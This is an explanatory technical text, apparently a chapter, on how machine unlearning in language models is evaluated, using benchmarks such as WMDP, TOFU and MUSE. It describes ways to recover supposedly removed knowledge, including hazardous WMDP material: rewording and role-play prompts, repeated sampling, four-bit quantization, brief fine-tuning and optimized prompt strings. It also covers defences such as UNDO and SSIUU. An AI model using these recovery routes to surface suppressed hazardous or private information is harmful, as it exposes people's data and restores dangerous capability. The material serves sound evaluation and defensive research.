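WMDP measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, since publishing questions about the most dangerous details would be dangerous. Li and colleagues asked experts to write questions about the precursors and components of that knowledge, and about closely related topics. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows. The original set had 4,157 questions, but researchers now often use a version with 3,668, as *TULIP*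 (2026) does. That version has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

If a model knows a share k of the answers to these four-choice questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + 0.25 × (1 − k).

By this formula, when CUT lowered a model's biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%, the share of questions the model could answer without guessing fell from 54% to about 6%. But a broken model that always picks the first answer would also score about 25%, so a score near that level could mean either that the model lost the knowledge or that unlearning damaged its ability to answer questions.

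### TOFU's truth ratio

Maini and colleagues wanted a measure that would expose a model that no longer states a fact but still finds it more likely than the alternatives. One of their questions asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and the wrong answers name other genres in a sentence of the same form. The truth ratio is

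(average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the correct answer).

Each probability p is adjusted for length by taking p^(1/n), where n is the number of words or word fragments in the answer. The correct answer is also reworded, because fine-tuning may have made the original wording unusually likely.

Suppose five wrong genres have adjusted probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.045, which average 0.025. If the correct genre has a probability of 0.10, the ratio is 0.025 / 0.10 = 0.25, so the model gives the correct answer four times the probability of the average wrong one. A model that never learned the fact would probably give the correct answer a probability closer to that average, such as 0.026, for a ratio of 0.96.

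Unlearning can also overshoot. If it lowers the probability of the correct answer to 0.005, the ratio becomes 5. The model now gives historical fiction an unusually low probability, which is a clue that it is the correct answer.

A single ratio is weak evidence, because some facts are easy to guess and some wrong answers are implausible. Maini and colleagues therefore calculate the ratio for every question in the forget set, for both the unlearned model and the retrained reference model, and compare the two distributions.

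### What a high p-value means

The comparison uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value x, the tester computes the share of each model's ratios that are at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any x. If 16 of the retrained model's 40 ratios and 26 of the unlearned model's 40 are at or below 0.8, the gap at 0.8 is 10/40, or 0.25.

The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, which is roughly the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality". A value below 0.05 conventionally means that the models differ. Above 0.05, the test hasn't found a difference, but that may be because there were too few questions. With n questions, a gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) to count as a difference:

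| Authors to forget | Questions | Smallest gap that counts as a difference | p-value for a gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.000007 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.00000000003 |

A gap of 0.25 that easily passes the test with two authors fails it by a wide margin with 20, so a high p-value on the smallest version of TOFU is weak evidence that two models are alike.

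None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 when there were two authors to forget. Later methods did much better, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99. However, that paper and *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) both give results from whichever pass through the data had the best forget quality. Picking the best of several p-values makes it more likely that a high one is due to luck. A developer with a real deletion request also has no retrained model to compare against, so it can't use forget quality to decide when to stop.

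The test also uses only one number per question. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a model. Forget quality rose from about 2 × 10⁻²¹ to 9 × 10⁻⁶, which looks like great progress but is still a clear fail. Yet when asked about one forgotten author's parents, the model still replied, word for word, that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Gradient ascent had made the reworded answers less likely but not the original ones. Forget quality was far worse when Cho and colleagues calculated it with the original wording.

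### Membership inference tests

A membership inference test is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on training texts than on similar texts from elsewhere. The answer can be sensitive even if the model reveals nothing else. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that Susan's record was in the training data learns her diagnosis.

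Lee and colleagues use a variant based on the least likely words in each text. They apply it to news articles from the forget set and to similar articles that the model was never trained on. They then calculate the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen article from the forget set looks less familiar than a randomly chosen article from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. The AUC was close to 0 for the original model, because the articles it was trained on nearly always looked more familiar, and 0.47 for the retrained model.

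The privacy score in MUSE is the percentage difference from the retrained model:

100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

When the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, the score can range from −100, if the forgotten articles always look too familiar, to about +113, if they always look too strange. NPO with a retain term scored 105.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, so the forgotten articles nearly always looked too strange.

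The AUC is an average, so it can hide the people who are most exposed. Suppose 1,000 patients have asked for deletion. A tester can still tell with certainty that 20 of their records were in the training data, while the other 980 look just like records the model was never trained on. The AUC is then 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. This is close to the ideal score of 0.5, even though 20 patients' records can still be detected.

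*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) notes that two tests with identical AUCs can perform differently when they may wrongly flag only one record in 100,000. Measuring performance at this low error rate better reveals whether anyone is badly exposed. The people at risk are probably those with unusual records, like the oddly shaped digits that Guo and colleagues found hardest to remove.

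The same problem affects any average over a forget set. A model that reproduces one phone number perfectly and gets 399 other questions completely wrong has an average score of 0.0025.

Ideally, a tester would examine each record separately by comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones. The guidelines for the 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of the model, but Maini and colleagues think producing that many copies of a language model would take too much compute.

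### Scores that reward failing to answer

Yoon and colleagues find that most scores reward a model for failing to answer rather than for resembling a model retrained without the data. Researchers typically ask about the forget set, compare the model's responses with the correct answers, and treat a lower match as better forgetting. But a retrained model wouldn't score zero. Before Maini and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the authors they had invented, its ROUGE-L score on the questions was 0.36, because some of the wording in an answer is easy to predict from the question.

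On the MUSE news articles, the retrained model still scored 20.8 for recitation and 33.1 for answering questions. Gradient ascent reduced both scores to 0, which Lee and colleagues count as success, and came closer than any other method to the privacy target. It was the best method they tested on news by the three criteria that matter to data owners, even though it destroyed the model's other abilities.

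Yoon and colleagues approve of how TOFU and MUSE's privacy test compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. But they note that several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and only checked whether the correct answers had disappeared. They regard RWKU as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge, and WMDP as a test of how far it suppresses a capability. Ranking methods by how often the model fails to answer correctly favors methods designed to block answers.

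王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (*China Science Daily*), reports an extreme case from a team at Hefei University of Technology. The team applied an existing unlearning method to a model that handles both images and text, then asked it which city a certain person lived in. The model repeated a single word over and over, and it gave the same word when shown a photograph and asked about the person's hair colour. Zenglin Shi, who led the team, observed that a model barely able to produce coherent text could get an excellent forgetting score if that score counted only how little private information the model revealed.

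*Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark designed to expose such damage. It contains 1,000 invented people, each with a computer-generated face, personal details and a medical image of an eye. The researchers ask about private facts linked to the pictures, private facts given only in text, and things anyone could see in the pictures, such as hair colour. Another AI model rates how much sense each answer makes on a scale from 0 to 10.

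Using gradient difference to remove 5% of the people lowered the ROUGE-L score for private facts linked to pictures from 0.676 to 0.021. A model never trained on these people scored 0.243, so 0.021 is a sign of damage. The score for describing what was visible in the same people's pictures fell from 0.686 to 0.016, and the rating for making sense fell from 7.92 to 1.69.

The team's own method kept the rating for making sense at 7.98 but reduced the score for private facts only to 0.460, so the model retained much of what it was supposed to forget. Shi acknowledges that questioners can still get some of the information out. These disclosures don't lower the rating, because an answer that reveals private facts can still be fluent and make sense.

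Maini and colleagues warned that a model damaged enough to produce gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities and so achieve a high forget quality. They also report retained ability, which reveals the damage if it is general. Cho and colleagues found a method that passed both checks, with nearly perfect forget quality and good retained ability after removing 20 authors. The model had broken down, but almost only on the forgotten authors. When asked what one forgotten author's father did for a living, it answered "the the the".

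A model can also score low and still disclose the information it was meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which NPO reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's new answer still contained the sensitive detail in different words.

### Comparing whole answers

Cho and colleagues suggest comparing everything the two models might say, instead of checking a few prepared answers. They draw 100 answers to each question from the retrained model R and 100 from the unlearned model U, and calculate

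average of log(R(x) / U(x)) over R's answers + average of log(U(x) / R(x)) over U's answers,

where R(x) and U(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer x. The total is zero if the models behave identically. It is large if either model often gives answers that the other finds very unlikely, so both gibberish and unusual refusals raise it.

Models retrained without the forgotten data give similar answers to questions about it. Cho and colleagues trained three such models with different random seeds and asked each about the job of the author's father. All three gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability between 15% and 41%. After unlearning with NPO, a model gave that answer a probability of about one in ten trillion.

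None of the five unlearning methods tested produced a model nearly as close to a retrained model as retrained models are to each other. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the retrained one as unlearning went on. The methods do much worse on this test than on forget quality. The test is also more convincing, but it still requires a retrained model, and it may be too strict for a company that would be happy for its chatbot to decline to answer.

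The scores also need testing. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) checks whether each of 12 scores distinguishes models known to have the knowledge from models known to lack it. It also checks whether each score stays stable after harmless changes to the model, such as storing its parameters with less precision.

Yoon and colleagues recommend reporting the usual scores alongside those of a reference model. They would also test for abilities the model may have learned from the forget set. For example, they would give the model trained on another company's maths solutions new maths problems and check whether it does better than the reference model. They also recommend briefly fine-tuning both models on harmless material, because forgotten answers that return only in the unlearned model were probably never removed.

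## Whether removed information can be recovered

A model can score well on an unlearning benchmark while Susan's phone number remains in its parameters, because it may only have stopped giving the number in reply to the benchmark's questions. In a recovery test, the tester tries to bring the information back by rewording the questions, asking them many times, compressing the model, or training it a little more. Anyone who can use a chatbot can reword and repeat questions. Compressing a model requires a copy of its parameters, and training it requires either a copy or a service that lets customers fine-tune it.

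### Changing the questions

Most benchmarks use plain questions, often in the same form as the texts used for unlearning. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the questions change in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on TOFU's 200 invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these worked through the prompt without changing the weights, and their forget quality (the p-value from the comparison with a retrained model) fell almost to zero as the number of authors to forget grew. The researchers therefore stress-tested only the other four, which fine-tune the model, using 40 questions about two forgotten authors.

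A second language model presented each question in eight styles, including role play, multiple choice and a fairly direct request, and reworded those that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

| Model | Forget quality | Share of tests with a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
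| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO, a variant of NPO that also trains on plausible substitute answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

SimNPO's forget quality was almost perfect, but its recovery rate was only about 13 percentage points below that of a model with no unlearning. Recovery didn't require an elaborate style, since the direct style succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of tests. Multiple choice did worst, at 45% to 70%.

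These rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic scoring on three. Two wrong answers had counted as recoveries, and one correct answer had fallen just below the threshold. In one of the wrong answers, which scored 0.739, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. The automatic scores closely tracked ROUGE-L, on which even a model never trained on TOFU's fictional authors scored 0.36. Such a model might pass the 0.2 threshold fairly often, but Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for one. They also acknowledge that they tested one small model on invented people.

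Gupta and colleagues also asked the same 40 questions in seven other languages, without the special styles. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They warn against comparing this figure directly with the others, because here they counted an answer as a leak only if it shared enough wording with the reference answer, which could miss correct answers worded differently. The model had also learned about the authors in English, and without a rate for the original model, it is hard to know how much it could ever have said about them in Hindi. Other languages are still worth testing, since *FAME* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 invented actors described in five languages, cites earlier evidence that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

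A tester can also keep the question and change how the model answers it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a test of 23 unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Anthropic then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers instead. Fourteen of the 23 models ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Some of those questions may be easy to guess, so a model without the knowledge could score above 25% on them. Even so, the letter test evidently underestimated how much knowledge many of the models had kept.

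Methods that better prevent recovery when the question changes often do so by damaging the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models and found that in most cases, either much of the knowledge returned after a small change of emphasis in the question, or the model lost its other abilities too.

### Asking many times

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Most benchmarks remove this randomness by always taking the most likely word, which makes results easy to repeat but misses the model's less frequent answers.

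If each answer has a probability p of disclosing the information, the probability that at least one of k answers does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, this comes to about 10% for ten answers and 63% for a hundred.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this on several benchmarks. They collected 200 answers to each question and calculated how likely a random batch of k answers would be to contain a disclosure. If c of n answers disclose the information, that probability is

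1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If two of the 200 answers disclose it, a batch of ten has a 9.8% chance of including at least one of them.

The TOFU test used a model with 1 billion parameters and a high randomness setting. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one, and the table shows the average over all questions.

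| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |

The retrained model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet the judge marked at least one of its 128 answers correct for 62% of the questions. With that many attempts, a model can guess an author's gender or genre. The judge's errors also add up, since a judge that wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred would wrongly accept at least one of 128 about 72% of the time.

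NPO's raw rate of 74.5% therefore greatly overstates how much extra knowledge repeated asking revealed. The better measure is the share of the gap between the original and retrained models that remains after unlearning. For a single answer, NPO leaves 3.7 of the 11.9 percentage points, or 31%. For 128 answers, it leaves 12.3 of 26.4 points, or 47%.

One of the MUSE news articles reports that a bus route to Hel in Poland is changing its number from 666 to 669. The model unlearned with NPO produced nonsense when it always chose the most likely next word, but one of its 64 randomly sampled answers gave 669. However, a number close to 666 isn't hard to guess in 64 attempts, and one of the retrained model's 64 answers also gave 669, although that model had never been trained on the article.

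Susan's phone number is a much better subject for this test. If a model without her data guessed the seven digits after 215, a hundred guesses would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the right number, so a single correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had retained it. A stranger might still not be able to use it, because if the model gives a hundred different numbers, the stranger has to find out which one is hers. Repeated questions are more dangerous when the person asking can easily check the answers, or when the right answer keeps coming up.

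Some models pass recovery tests because unlearning has damaged their ability to answer questions. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, the model unlearned with NPO scored 26% however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues collected. When they added "I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they removed the options, it wrote gibberish. Their own method, designed to resist repeated questions, reduced the TOFU rate for 128 answers to 4.1% while preserving other abilities. Because the retrained model's rate was much higher, at 62.2%, this result is better evidence of strong suppression than of removal.

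### Compressing the weights

Developers often quantize a model's weights, storing them at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. A weight normally takes up 16 or 32 bits. A four-bit weight can have only 16 different values, so the software has to round every weight to the nearest one.

In the simplest scheme, the gap between neighbouring values is

largest weight / 2^(N − 1),

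where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 at four bits and about 1.6 at eight. Suppose unlearning has changed a weight from 30 to 33. At four bits both numbers become 25, and the change disappears. At eight bits they become 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on MUSE in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. At full precision, models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83% after the models were compressed to four bits. The scores below measure how closely the models could recite the Harry Potter books.

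| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Gradient ascent with a retain term scored close to the retrained model at full precision, but at four bits the resulting model reproduced the books almost as well as the original model did at that precision. Gradient ascent alone passed at every precision, but it also reduced the model's score on the retain set to zero.

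This evidence is unusually clear because rounding a weight can't teach a model the text of a novel, so whatever came back must have been in the weights already. As a further check, compressing the retrained model didn't improve its recitation at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got similar results with two more advanced compression methods, which use a sample of general text to reduce rounding errors.

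Compression can also undo unlearning by accident. A hospital that downloads an unlearned open-weight model and compresses it to run on its own computers may restore the material without knowing that anyone had tried to remove it. A developer that plans to offer a four-bit version needs to test that version, since results at full precision may not apply. These experiments date from 2024, and a method that changes the weights more could be less vulnerable.

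### Training the model a little more

A relearning test checks whether brief fine-tuning brings back material that a model has unlearned. If the fine-tuning texts contain the answers, a better score is weak evidence of recovery, because a model that never had the knowledge could learn it from them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) therefore requires that the texts give no direct information about the test questions. In one of its experiments, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel recited it again after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

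Very little training may be enough to recover removed information. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model whose score on WMDP's biosecurity questions RMU had reduced from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%. Five harmless examples could hardly contain the answers to more than 1,200 questions. K-FADE's suppression was similarly fragile.

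How closely a text relates to the forgotten material seems to matter less for restoring it than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested. In BLUR, closely related texts restored more of the material than loosely related ones. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of texts differed in size, so some gave the model more training than others. When they allowed the same number of training steps for every set and recorded the best score along the way, most of the difference disappeared. On a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless placeholder text in mock Latin worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

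They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more, and tested this on TOFU with models that had unlearned ten authors. They tested whether a model could still give an author's full name when told the person's birthplace and date of birth. After the unlearning, they fine-tuned one group of models on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another group on questions that asked for full names in the same form as the test, but about different authors.

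Training on questions about other authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, a few steps of training on questions about other authors brought names back, while questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though those questions contained the names.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured how alike two sentences are with

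1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

For example, "cat" and "cart" have a similarity of 0.75, because turning one into the other takes one edit and the longer word has four letters. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. The result is probably because unlearning had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names, so training on that phrasing led the model to give the names again.

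Sentence structure probably matters less outside TOFU, because GPT-4 wrote TOFU's thousands of questions and answers to much the same pattern. BLUR's texts are more varied, and their similarity to the test questions ranged only from 0.18 to 0.23, so the BLUR results are weaker evidence for the same explanation. Still, the finding is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A company can search uploaded files for a forbidden subject or for Susan's name, but it is unlikely to reject harmless questions about other people because of their sentence structure.

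### Telling recovery from fresh learning

A relearning test can accidentally teach a model new things, even when the training texts don't contain the answers. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, so its training data couldn't have included TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose significantly, apparently because the invented authors have enough in common for a model to learn what a typical correct answer looks like. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester might easily have reported that its old knowledge had returned.

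Prompts can add information too. Some researchers search by computer for text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain all of those answers.

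That calculation shows only what is possible, since a search that uses a handful of questions has no obvious way to find the answers to the rest. Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a copy of a model on the biosecurity questions until it had memorised them, then used the copy to find a string. Adding the string to the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had never undergone unlearning.

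The most direct safeguard is to run the same test on a reference model retrained without the removed data and see whether it improves as much as the unlearned model. This can't be done for facts about biological weapons in Llama 3, because nobody has a version of the model that learned everything except those facts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for large models that doesn't require a retrained one. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing the year of one historical event, for example, doesn't generally reveal the exact year of another. They made a model unlearn 785 such facts, divided the facts at random into five equal parts, then fine-tuned the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Since the 157 facts in the fifth part can't be inferred from the 628 used for training, a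 high score suggests that the model had retained them and that the training made it state them again.

Their measure is

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part / original model's accuracy on the fifth part,

with both models fine-tuned on the other four parts first. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, using the dates of events, general knowledge, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. Where unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. Even much stronger unlearning, which severely damaged the model's other abilities, left most of the dates recoverable.

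A rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing contributes to both models' scores. If the original model scored 65% on four-choice questions, the unlearned model would score 57%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 40 and 32 points, so the proportion is 80%, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their facts were independent. They generated random names and birth years, took a model that had never been taught any of them, and fine-tuned it on four of the five parts. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The historical dates and WMDP questions can't be checked this way because every available model has already learned about them, so those results depend more on the researchers' judgment that the questions don't overlap.

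A model had to learn the random birthdays by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it remained high after RMU. Guessing alone would produce a rate of at least 25%, so the first two methods may have removed most of what the model had learned. Facts learned during fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, which teach the unwanted material by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for a request about a model's original training data. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind and don't claim to have settled the question.

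### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to check whether the company has removed Susan's data.

If a test recovers a phone number that was in her deleted messages, and neither the prompts nor the new training texts contained it, the auditor can conclude that the model still held it, without averaging over hundreds of questions. The company might object that the number also appears in Carlos's blog post, which nobody asked it to remove. That defence is reasonable if the company promised to delete her messages, but not if it promised that the model no longer contained her number.

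A failed test is harder to interpret when the model could have guessed the answer. If the test makes the model say that Susan has diabetes, the auditor needs to know how often a model trained without her messages would say the same. Ideally, the auditor would check this on a model retrained without them. If no such model is available, the auditor can ask about similar people who were never in the training data. A recovery rate of 70% may indicate a serious problem if the comparison rate is 5%, but hardly any problem if it is 65%.

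A pass supports only the narrower conclusion that particular tests, with a particular amount of effort, didn't recover the information. If an auditor asks for the number 200 times and never gets it, the true rate of disclosure could still be as high as 1.5%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, another hundred answers would have a 78% chance of including the number. More failed attempts would lower the 1.5% limit but never bring it to zero.

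Even a demanding relearning test can miss information that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some of the facts might not bring back the others. Their design requires a list of separate facts, so it can't test whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming. The auditor also has to check that the model still works.

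How much passing the tests shows depends on who can use the model. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning, tests with changed and repeated questions cover most of what an outsider could do. If it publishes the weights, the auditor should also compress and fine-tune the model, because others will. The EDPB's test for anonymity likewise depends on the means people are likely to use. The auditor could report that several serious attempts failed to extract Susan's number, which may be enough for the regulator, but couldn't honestly certify that the number was gone.

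## Why knowledge persists, and methods meant to remove it for good

Knowledge that returns after compression, or after a little harmless fine-tuning, must have stayed in the model. The crudeness of the usual unlearning losses is not enough to explain why. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the knowledge stays even when a better loss makes the model's outputs match a retrained model's exactly.

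### Why correct outputs don't prove removal

They trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion words and word fragments each of English and Korean, and then tried to remove the Korean. The model was small enough that they could also retrain a reference model on only the English. They fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on texts in both languages. The loss was the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are, and it fell almost to zero, the value for identical predictions.

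No company would do this, because a company with a properly retrained model could use that model instead. The experiment is a best case for any method that works by adjusting outputs.

Next, they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest learning for each model. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, even though their predictions had been nearly identical before fine-tuning. A second experiment, in which a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

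To test whether copying another model was enough to speed up later learning, Lee and colleagues trained a third model. It started from random parameters, copied the English-only model in the same way, and then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two copies had the same target and loss and differed only in their starting parameters, so the bilingual model must have learned Korean faster because of what was left of its original training.

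This is possible because many different sets of parameters produce the same outputs. Suppose the office salary model had two parameters, a and b, and its output was a − b. The original model has a = 50 and b = 0. Retraining without the deleted salary would give a = 32 and b = 0, but fine-tuning could instead leave a at 50 and raise b to 18. Both models output 32, so the loss is the same for both, but in the fine-tuned model, anything that pushes b back towards zero moves the output back towards 50.

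The English-only model could learn Korean too, given enough text. Removal takes away a model's head start, but somebody can still teach it the same material.

### UNDO: damaging the model and repairing it

Results from the third model suggested a remedy, which is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new model, with random initial parameters, to imitate the unlearned one. Developers already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that never appears in them. Lee and colleagues tried distillation after gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words. It slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the speed of a retrained model.

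The new model also copies the old one's faults. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The even-spreading method left it with 80% and 1.3%, and distillation worked better after that method than after RMU.

Training a whole new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer first unlearns with an ordinary method, which gives a model with parameters θ. The developer then damages a copy of that model by setting its parameters to

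(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a set of random numbers like those that training normally starts from. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to throw away, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy is completely random. Finally, the developer distils the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy has regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone once through the training data.

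Lee and colleagues mostly compared UNDO with other methods at α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. At those settings, a parameter of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212.

Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the parameter, and shrinking without noise can also work. The aim is to damage the whole network, including its hidden knowledge, and then repair only the behaviour that the teacher still shows.

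More damage slows relearning but lengthens the repair. For Korean, a damage level of α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic task needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, or about 200,000 of the 2 billion words and word fragments, while perfect filtering would require classifying every document.

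The saving in compute may be smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues count training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about a third to the compute per step, so 60% to 80% would become 80% to 107%. The saving in labels remains, and a company that was going to distil its model anyway would need little extra compute.

UNDO did less well on a model trained in the ordinary way. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. It slowed relearning, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. That is plausible, but the strongest results still come from small models and synthetic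 tasks. English and Korean are also much easier to separate than harmless and harmful biology.

### Neurons that hide a fact

UNDO damages every parameter because it doesn't rely on locating the knowledge. Other researchers have looked for the specific changes that make unlearning easy to reverse, hoping to find a fix that alters less of the model.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found something much like the parameter b in the office example. They measured each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying the neuron's value (a single number among the model's activations) by the gradient of the answer's probability. A positive result means the neuron pushes the model towards the answer, and a negative result means it pushes the model away. Removing a fact should shrink the positive influences. But when they made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about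 celebrities, common methods left the neurons that supplied the facts largely intact and mostly increased the negative influences, which counteracted those neurons.

Their remedy, SSIUU, penalizes changes to negative influences during unlearning, so training has to reduce the loss mainly by weakening positive ones. They combined it with gradient difference, then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on other forgotten facts. The model answered 15% correctly, compared with 48% after gradient difference alone. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary instructions instead, the figures were 13% and 33%, respectively.

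NPO did nearly as well as SSIUU in the first of these tests, at 18%. On a Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuning on 30% of the forgotten facts raised SSIUU's score to 29%, so some of the knowledge probably survived there too.

### Changing what fine-tuning doesn't restore

Fine-tuning reverses some changes to a model much faster than others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most from text to text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect what many texts have in common. The remaining directions, called minor components, reflect what is particular to a few texts. Unlearning mostly changed activations along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes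 along the minor components lasted better.

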